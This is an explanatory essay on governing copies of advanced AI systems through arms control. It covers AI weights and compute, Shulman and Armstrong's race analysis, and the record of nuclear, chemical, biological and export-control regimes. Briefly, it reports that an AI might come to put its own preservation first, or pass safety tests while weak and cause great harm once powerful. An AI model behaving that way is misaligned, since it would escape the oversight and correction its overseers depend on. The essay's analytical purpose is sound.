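# Arms control as a model for governing copies of advanced AI systems

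## Why would anyone control copies of an AI system like weapons?

Arms control for artificial intelligence is the proposal that governments treat the most capable AI systems much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, by guarding them, limiting how many a state may operate, and agreeing with rivals on ways to check compliance. It mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Supporters point out that anyone who has a program can copy it, and they guess that a state with one such system would want to run a great many. The idea has been in print since at least 2009. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, discusses the superpower rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a rapid détente based on AI arms control.

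### Weights, copies and compute

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Developers train the network by feeding it examples. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and after very many adjustments the network can do things nobody programmed by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

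Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. A stored copy is a copy of that file on a disk or server, and it does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and starts it. A running copy is one working instance of the model, and it occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as it works. One stored copy is enough to start as many running copies as its owner has chips for, and having more stored copies does not raise that limit.

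Developers need compute, meaning chips and the processing they perform, both to train a model and to run it. Producing the first set of weights is very expensive. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but running each copy adds further expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from refinements after the main training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. An owner with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running more copies and running fewer that each work longer on a problem.

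Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model afterwards, because every downloader has a stored copy.

### Arms control, nonproliferation and deterrence

Arms control has a wider meaning among specialists than in the news. In *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, Larsen and Wirtz (2009) define it as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential. Such an agreement may cover the location, number, readiness or type of weapons. It doesn't need a treaty, inspectors or a means of enforcement, although Cold War audiences came to expect all three. Washington and Moscow did without them in the informal Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992. Arms control can even mean more weapons, since two rivals might agree to increase some category of them if the increase made war in a crisis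 less likely.

It seems odd for a state to let its safety depend partly on an adversary's cooperation. In the classic justification for arms control, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither side wants, spending less on the competition, and keeping any war that does come smaller and less violent (their 1961 definition is reproduced in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Without some agreement, each side assumes the worst about the other's preparations and responds with its own, a pattern specialists call the security dilemma.

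Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a weapon from those who do not yet have it. Larsen and Wirtz include it in arms control in the broadest sense, but arms control in the narrower sense limits states that have the weapon or could soon build it, while nonproliferation limits everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explains that under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without the bomb promise not to acquire it and accept inspections at their civilian nuclear facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that "nonproliferation" in AI policy typically refers to chips, which governments can withhold through export controls.

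Deterrence requires no agreement. A state deters an attack by threatening to make the attacker lose more than it could gain. The nuclear threat became mutual once the American monopoly on the bomb ended, after roughly four years according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

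### The argument in steps

The argument for controlling copies of an AI system like weapons has five premises and a conclusion. Some premises are empirical and depend on facts about the technology and its security. Others are strategic and depend on what states want and what they expect of one another.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system confers decisive power on whoever holds it. (Empirical as to what the system can do, strategic as to whether rivals have an answer.)
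2. Anyone who has the weights can copy the system. (Empirical.)
3. What the copies do depends on who directs them. (Empirical.)
4. A hostile state may obtain a copy. (Empirical as to whether it could, strategic as to whether it would try.)
5. Whoever holds the system gains by running more copies. (Strategic.)
6. Therefore the direction of the system must be under the kind of control that governs a weapon. (Conclusion.)

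Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems can be copied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through chips, points out that people who gain access to a model's weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* goes much further, imagining a human-level system that works at digital speed without rest and coordinates with trillions of copies of itself. There might be enough storage for that many copies, but nobody could run close to that number without enough chips.

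Advanced AI might not give a state decisive power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI could rupture the balance of power, and their main concern is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. But if nuclear deterrence survived the arrival of AGI, a state with AGI could become richer and stronger than its rival and still have to fear that rival's missiles. The first premise would then hold only in a weak form.

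Military command assumes that a weapon has no aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* describes how an AI system might come to put its own preservation first. A human operator could give it that goal explicitly, for instance to advance an ideology, or the goal could emerge without anyone intending it. Strict rules about who may give orders would guard against a malicious operator but would do little about a goal that no operator chose.

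The gain from extra copies depends partly on how many a rival runs. A state that expects its rival to run a million copies has a reason to run two million, but it would have less reason if it could confirm that the rival had stopped at a thousand. An agreement could therefore reduce that gain, even though it couldn't make the files hard to copy.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the controls states use on weapons would work on copies of an AI system. "Control" can also mean several things. If the worry is that a hostile state will get a copy, the remedy is nonproliferation, which means guarding the weights. If the worry is that both sides will run ever more copies, the remedy is arms control, which means an agreed limit on their number. If the worry is who gives the orders, the state that holds the system needs a domestic chain of command, which no treaty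 with a rival will provide. Someone could want one of these and think the others hopeless or unnecessary.

### Shulman and Armstrong on the nuclear race

By 2009, several writers had called for regulation to slow the development of software at least as capable as skilled humans, because such programs might design their own successors too fast for people to deliberate or supervise. Opponents replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited the failures of efforts against nuclear proliferation. The researcher Carl Shulman took up the nuclear comparison in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) and looked for considerations that distinguish the software case from the nuclear one. Where the two cases differ, the nuclear record cannot settle whether regulating software would work.

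Two years later, in an extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong considered a race between states. They built on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems greatly accelerate technological progress by doing AI research themselves. They thought such a race might differ from the nuclear arms race in three ways.

One reason is that a small lead in AI may become a large military gap. Proponents of such controls were worried about the pace of invention rather than robots on the battlefield, since a state that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. In a hypothetical case where a state is six months behind and the leader's AI systems make research twenty times faster during those months, the lagging state ends up ten years behind at the old pace. Proponents argued that a lead of many technological generations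 is far more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

Technological leads have sometimes lasted years. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. But the Soviet test of 1949 benefited from extensive espionage, and Britain had formally taken part in the American project. A leader keeps its advantage only if it improves faster than its discoveries spread, a balance that Shulman and Armstrong meant to examine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives a rough figure for today. If the leading groups neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders can learn only from the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind. That lead is within the range Shulman and Armstrong thought might be enough, provided the acceleration is as large as they supposed.

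Developing the system may also be dangerous, apart from any use of it. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they judged this extremely improbable from informal calculations, and the formal analysis came only after the tests. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a catastrophe. With AI, Shulman and Armstrong thought the risk was more than trivial, partly because a system might behave well in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful. A state trying to be first would risk an accident that threatened all of humanity, for benefits that only it would receive.

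In their account, more compute would let AI systems run faster or as many more copies. Progress would speed up, and people could no longer supervise the work in detail. A competitor that held back for this reason would fall behind, so the lead would tend to go to whoever was most optimistic or most cavalier about the risk. They also sketched a formal model of this race.

Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, would be harder too. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders can see, as Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes, but outsiders cannot see software running. A nuclear bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, can proceed with skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verifying an agreement would require very intrusive monitoring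 of scientists and computers across whole countries. States might also gain more from cheating. A breach of a nuclear agreement can be punished afterwards, but a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the punishment.

They concluded that states would gain more from AI control than from nuclear control but would find it harder to coordinate. The gain would be larger because most countries can tolerate a new nuclear power, given stable deterrence and the protection that existing nuclear powers extend to their allies, whereas an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every state to an accident or to one power's dominance. Coordination would be harder because AI has both civilian and military uses, and they expected governments to find it very hard to give up large economic and humanitarian benefits to avoid a distant and unpredictable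 danger. They thought early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, and those powers could then enforce safety rules on everyone else. This would be control by monopoly rather than an agreement between rivals, and they noted that a national monopoly might become permanent and possibly totalitarian.

This argument is weaker without an intelligence explosion. If AI progress doesn't accelerate sharply, a small lead stays small, sanctions can still reach a cheat, and much of the special gain from a treaty disappears. Their pessimism about inspection is also less justified for hardware than it was in 2011, when "computing hardware" sounded like something any laboratory had. The chips for a leading system now cost a great deal, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens them to nuclear material because inspectors could count them and because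 they come through a concentrated supply chain. Researchers and their ideas are still as hard to monitor as they were then.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Later work includes Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), who considered possible arms races over AGI and ways of managing them. By 2025 there was enough of this work for a systematic review. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. The review included works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was to give insight into AI risks or governance. It excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular applications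 such as AI-enabled weapons. Forty-three works remained. This procedure favours writers who think the comparison is worth making, so the collection is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how well it fits.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Studies of the early development of transformative technologies look back to the years around the first atomic bomb, and several are about whether secrecy worked. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research quiet, with limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader had the security of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Writers on international security and strategy borrow ideas about deterrence and the control of scarce inputs, but they tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong name for AI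 competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon system.

The favourite model in writing on international institutions and agreements is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Most analyses also stress the model's limits: the agency has had trouble with enforcement, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. Newer, fairly optimistic studies of domestic safety regulation use nuclear power plants as a model, and one proposal would have AI developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold. The argument about copies falls mostly under strategy and institutions, which also draw the most objections.

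Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons cite the intangibility of software, the speed of progress, the dominant role of private companies and the difficulty of verification. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still has three uses that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. First, it supplies a vocabulary. Nuclear strategists developed precise ideas about deterrence and stability, which writers can use to state exactly how an AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one. Second, it can serve as a warning, because studying the differences can reveal that a nuclear institution would fail for AI. Third, it widens the range of options that people will discuss. In the 1940s influential figures seriously proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, most formally in the Baruch Plan, and that history makes it easier to raise equally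 drastic ideas about AI. However, the Baruch Plan failed, and having a precedent does not make a proposal sound.

The step-by-step argument requires more than any of this. It concludes that states should transfer weapons controls to AI systems, and direct transfer, as Hatz grants, requires close similarity. A difference between a warhead and a file is therefore an objection to the argument, but only for the controls it affects. Guards and audits work on uranium partly because uranium is scarce and physical. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), published weights resemble encryption more than they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so the paper looks to hardware for points where governments could intervene. But agreements between nuclear rivals rested on a common interest in avoiding a ruinous war, and nothing in the nature of software rules out a similar interest.

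## How do the existing weapons regimes work, and how well?

Governments have tried several ways of controlling dangerous weapons, and some have worked much better than others. Until a few years ago, the United States and Russia capped their long-range nuclear forces and inspected each other's bases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits most of the world's states never to build nuclear weapons. Two other treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. Exporting countries coordinate their sales of sensitive technology through informal groups.

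| Regime | What it limits | What anyone counts | Who checks | What follows a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2011–2026) | Long-range US and Russian nuclear forces | Warheads, missiles, bombers, launchers | Each side, by satellite and inspection | Talks in a joint commission, countermeasures, withdrawal | Both sides met the limits in 2018; inspections stopped in 2020; no successor |
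| NPT, with international safeguards | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Referral to the UN Security Council | Nine nuclear-armed states; inspectors missed several secret sites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Tonnes of agent; output of listed chemicals | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; Syria cheated |
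| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Nothing | Nobody | Complaint to the UN Security Council | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Supplier groups | Exports of listed technology | Nothing in total; each sale needs a licence | Each exporting government | No collective penalty | Delays for some buyers; smugglers found ways round |

Inspectors are less common in arms control than the best-known regimes suggest. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides. At the top of its scale, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states declare. Lower down, states report on themselves and nobody checks, or they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements provide no oversight at all. The count weights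 an obscure regional treaty the same as the NPT, so it is a poor guide to how tightly states control the worst weapons. Still, it suggests that states often sign limits they have no way of checking.

### New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that the United States and Russia can use to strike each other's territory. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists three limits for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. "Deployed" roughly means ready to use. Negotiators added the limit of 800 to prevent breakout, a sudden expansion by a state that has kept a large reserve of empty launchers.

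The treaty counted warheads partly by convention. A missile counted as the number of warheads on it. A heavy bomber counted as one, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally keeps nuclear bombs aboard its bombers and inspectors would have found nothing to count. Warheads in storage did not count, so the treaty limited what each side could launch quickly but not its total stockpile.

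Checking began with a database that each government gave the other, listing its missiles, bombers and launchers, their locations and the number of warheads on each missile. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. When one government moved a listed item, it notified the other. Russia, for instance, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Each government could then use satellites to check whether the other's movements matched its declarations.

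Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites couldn't do. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile to check, and a government that had secretly loaded extra warheads could not know which one they would pick. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

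The treaty relied on launchers because they are easy to find. *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013) explains that strategic launchers are much easier to see from a distance than individual warheads, so a limit on every warhead would need more inspections at many more places. An intact seal on a container would give an inspector some confidence that nobody had touched the warhead since it was sealed. But crews would have to open the containers for maintenance, probably with no foreigner in the room because the design is secret. After that, the inspecting side could not be sure the object was a real warhead until inspectors measured it again.

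Both governments announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. According to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and exactly 800 launchers and bombers in total on 1 March 2023. By then verification had largely stopped. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the State Department (2023) reports that Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data.

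Washington had no court to appeal to and retaliated by withholding information, including telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. At the end of 2024 the State Department (2025) still could not certify that Russia was complying. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) recounts that American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. They reached that judgement with satellites and other national intelligence, without inspectors.

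The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably keep counting the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from afar with fairly high confidence, but that confidence in the warhead limit would decline over time without notifications and visits.

The limits roughly held for almost six years after the inspections stopped. One reason may be that both militaries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the ceilings would stay. This record gives some support to the idea that an agreement can survive a difficult period, but six years is short for a missile programme, and both sides may have been continuing habits they formed while inspections were taking place.

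In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic forces. The countries also lost the treaty's joint commission for settling disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that they also lost the treaty's commitment not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

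Talks on a replacement had not begun by late November 2026. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to negotiate. Later that month, however, his deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings on the sidelines of international events, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

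### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

New START restrained two countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, mainly aims to stop other countries from acquiring them. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties agree to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

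IAEA inspections are unequal by design. States without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under the agency's checks, known as safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International reports that at the end of 2024 the agency could vouch for selected facilities in those five countries and did not have access to the rest.

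In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa secretly built a handful of bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty.

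The NPT explains only part of the gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and a gloomy forecast helped his case. Bombs are also expensive, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want one. But the NPT let undecided governments see that their neighbours had also held back, and inspections made that easier to believe.

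The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed to agree on an outcome document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. According to Perry World House (2026), the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The failure did not change any party's legal obligations, and inspections continue as before, but it shows how little the parties can now agree on while the nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence and the last limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals have expired.

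### How the IAEA keeps account of nuclear material

A state needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining this material as the hardest step, and designing and assembling the weapon as comparatively simple. Because both materials are rare and radioactive, inspectors can measure them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has built its system around these measurements, a method called material accountancy.

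The state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Each plant then runs accounts, rather as a warehouse does, and now and again it closes the books and takes a physical inventory. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They compare the results with the records using a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

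Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. According to its records, 105 should remain. If the inventory comes to 104.2, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, some may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The inspectors have to decide whether the gap is larger than ordinary measurement error could explain.

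They also need to know how large a loss would matter. The agency measures this by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of it in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way, because a state might manage with less.

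Accounts alone cannot always detect a loss of that size. A large plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take enough for a bomb and the books would still look normal. Closing the books more often helps, because less material passes through between inventories. The agency also uses cameras to watch for movement and puts seals on containers that nobody should need to open. Seals are cheap and useful, but a simple one shows that someone broke it, not when or why.

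Safeguards goals cover time as well as quantity, because detecting a diversion is of little use after the bomb is finished. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the IAEA's goals to 1977, when the agency's advisers proposed values for the quantity of material to be detected, the detection time, the probability of detection and the false alarm rate. The advisers described these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

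Iran shows what happens when inspectors cannot get in. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal and told it that verification was overdue. By November 2026 the agency had not checked the stockpile for about seventeen months. It reported that, without this evidence, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some material, but it did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

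### The search for sites that nobody has declared

Material accountancy covers only what a state declares, so a government that wants a secret weapon can build an undeclared plant. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons this way while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and the extent of its programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that it has offered to states since 1997. A state that accepts it declares more, including some sites that hold no nuclear material, and gives inspectors wider access at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles left by enrichment. The agency also studies its own information and receives tips from national intelligence services, which have the spies and satellites it lacks. Without the protocol, the agency can still ask to visit a suspicious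 place, but doing so is much harder politically.

IAEA safeguards have wide but uneven coverage. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements that year, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of those 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which means it had also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For most other states, its conclusions covered only the material they had declared.

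The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 states. These states have, or say they have, very little nuclear material, and they still use an old form of agreement for such cases. According to the IAEA, this form suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The agency therefore has no good way to find out whether any of the 15 is hiding anything, though probably none is.

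Baker's review of the record is more favourable than the Iraqi case would suggest. When he wrote in 2023, there had been no known major failure of the strongest version of safeguards, which includes the Additional Protocol, or of the strongest systems for verifying American-Russian treaties and nuclear test bans. Failures that nobody noticed would be missing from this record. The earlier, weaker version of safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though in each case other people discovered the programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. The stronger safeguards can work only in states that keep applying the protocol, and Iran stopped in 2021 after applying it for some years.

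Inspectors can also discover undeclared activity late. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that had ended about two decades earlier, in the early 2000s. It still could not tell whether the nuclear material from those locations remained outside its control.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot force their way into a site, but when the agency's board finds a breach, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of the agency's November 2026 report as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the sequence of events in Iran. The board declared Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, and the Israeli attacks began the next day. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection arrangements that September, but Iran declared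 them void in November. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. Two months later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but inspectors had still never seen.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than any nuclear treaty because it both bans the weapon for everyone and provides inspectors to check. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Members with chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. Eight countries did so, destroying about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent in total. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than a decade after the extended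 deadline of 2012.

A stockpile is fairly easy to count, but the chemical industry is harder to control because many ingredients of poison gas also go into plastics, pesticides and medicines. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into lists by their danger and their ordinary uses. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Companies can make common industrial chemicals in bulk, but above certain amounts their governments must declare the plants, and inspectors may visit.

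Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has. Governments may fear retaliation, or worry that finding nothing would clear a guilty state.

Syria is the clearest failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped to remove and destroy them, and inspectors verified the destruction, but Syria had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later attributed further attacks with sarin and chlorine to the Syrian air force. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons on civilians.

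### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. It bans biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limit, and the same culture of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Members can submit an annual form about their laboratories, but many never do, and nobody checks the forms. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members can veto any action.

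The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it signed. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many at institutes disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research centres. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the outbreak had a military cause.

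Inspections would certainly have made it harder to run large biological weapons plants in secret. But inspectors might have found only fermenters and freezers that a vaccine maker also needs, and a weapons programme can regrow its stocks from small samples. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of US drug companies and the US biodefence programme. Nobody has revived the draft since.

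### The supplier groups

Some governments try to stop a weapon from spreading by controlling who can buy the parts. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987 and has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly enough for a simple nuclear warhead. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 and has 42 members. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as certain electronics.

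All three groups work in much the same way. Members agree by consensus on a list of items, and each government then decides under its own law whether to license a sale. Members share some information about these decisions. The groups have no inspectors and set no ceiling on total sales, and a member that approves a doubtful export faces little more than criticism from the others. Because of the consensus rule, any one member can hold up an addition to the list, including Russia, which belongs to all three groups.

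These controls have hindered some programmes. Pressure from missile-exporting countries helped to end the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with help from firms and workshops in several countries. North Korea has also sold missiles without joining any export-control group. Export controls delay programmes, and the length of the delay depends on whether the buyer can find another seller or learn to make the part at home.

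*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement together as precedents for restricting the chips that train AI models. These three regimes offer very different amounts of assurance. An AI agreement modelled on Wassenaar would give nobody the right to enter a data centre.

### What the more successful regimes had in common

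Arms control has worked best when states had something physical to count. They can count missile launchers because they are large, and they can track plutonium because it is radioactive and nerve agent because it is stored in tanks. Nuclear tests can't be counted in advance, but they shake the ground and release particles. Baker describes an international network of about 300 stations that looks for these signs, and he found no clear violation of the test-ban treaties in force. Biological weapons offer nothing similar to count or detect, and the treaty that bans them has the worst record of the five regimes.

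Few suppliers help too. New Russian missiles came out of a known factory, and few countries can enrich uranium on a large scale. I would be wary of treating this as essential, however many nuclear examples there are,

 because chemical plants are everywhere and the chemical ban still emptied the declared bunkers. Most armies had come to see poison gas as an awkward weapon of limited use against protected troops, so giving it up cost them little.

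The successful treaties also left most civilian activity unrestricted. Countries without nuclear weapons can still run reactors, and chemical companies can still sell solvents. The treaties did require some intrusion. Nearly every state agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Negotiators worried throughout about commercial secrets and the cost of interruptions, and those worries helped to defeat the biological weapons protocol.

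Rivals also have to want the limit at the same time. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. They think the most durable regimes came about when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. This explanation fits the end of the Cold War, when cuts to the two largest arsenals began to bring the world total down from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It fits 2026 less well, since the United States and Russia still have a great deal to lose and have let their last treaty expire.

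Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one. Nuclear safeguards started with research reactors and spread to every nuclear facility in a country. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range ones. Governments strengthened safeguards largely because Iraq had come so close to building a bomb, and they were able to learn from that mistake because Iraq had not yet finished one.

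## What changes when the thing to be controlled can be copied?

A warhead can be in only one place, so a state that hands it over no longer has it. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, trains took about 1,900 strategic warheads to Russia, the last of them in 1996. But a state that surrendered the weights of an AI model could keep a copy, and no inspector could be certain that it hadn't. Destroying the file in front of witnesses wouldn't rule out other copies either.

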